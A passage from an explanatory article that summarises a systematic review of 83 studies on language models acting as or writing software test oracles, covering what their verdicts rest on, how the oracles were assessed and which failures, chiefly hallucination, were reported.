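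When researchers insert artificial faults, as in the study of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, they know how many faults there are to find, but these faults may differ from the mistakes developers make. Field studies and experiments with inserted faults are therefore most useful together, ideally using the same projects and the same judge.

### What the verdicts in 83 studies rest on

A literature review can show whether other researchers have filled these gaps. Mughal and Bilal's systematic review covers 83 studies of language models used to write or act as test oracles. They found 54 by searching three databases and the other 29 by following citations, so figures based on 54 studies describe only part of the final set. About four fifths of the studies were published in 2025 or 2026.

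They classified each study by the main source of authority for its verdicts, meaning what someone could point to if a developer challenged one.

| Main source of authority | Studies |
|---|---|
| A description of the intended behaviour | 35 |
| The current code or its tests | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 |
| People's judgement | 7 |
| Other programs for the same task | 5 |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 |

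In 42 of the 83 studies, the methods reached a verdict without a specification. They can therefore be used on undocumented code, but there is little to check a doubtful verdict against. If the verdict rests only on the model's own knowledge, nothing outside the model can reveal a mistake.

In 65 studies, the model wrote something that other software then checked, such as a line of test code. The model itself gave the verdict in only 16, and in the other two it checked an oracle that came from elsewhere. None of the 16 based the verdict mainly on other programs for the same task, so the review has almost no evidence about using models to arbitrate between candidate programs.

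The studies also rarely tested whether their oracles catch bugs. In 52 of them, researchers compared the oracle with a known correct one, but an oracle can closely resemble a correct one and still miss the condition that would reveal a bug. Researchers inspected the oracle by hand in 19 studies and tested it with artificial faults in only 13. Three studies didn't assess the oracle's quality.

Hallucination, in which a model asserts behaviour that the program doesn't have, was the most widely discussed failure. Sixty studies discussed it, and 44 observed it in their own results. Weak or missing checks came next, with 38 studies. Only 11 reported oracles that were too strict and rejected correct behaviour. These are counts of papers, not errors, so they don't show that false rejection is rare. Jin and Chen measured it directly and found it very common. A method that keeps only tests that pass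 on the current code will seldom reveal it.

The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out many recent experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 screened titles and abstracts first and excluded 2,067 records. Two of the reviewers checked a sample of 207 of these and found one that belonged in the next round, which suggests that about nine of the rest were also wrongly excluded. That is too few to change the ranking of the sources of authority, but enough to reverse the finding that a narrow majority of studies used no specification.
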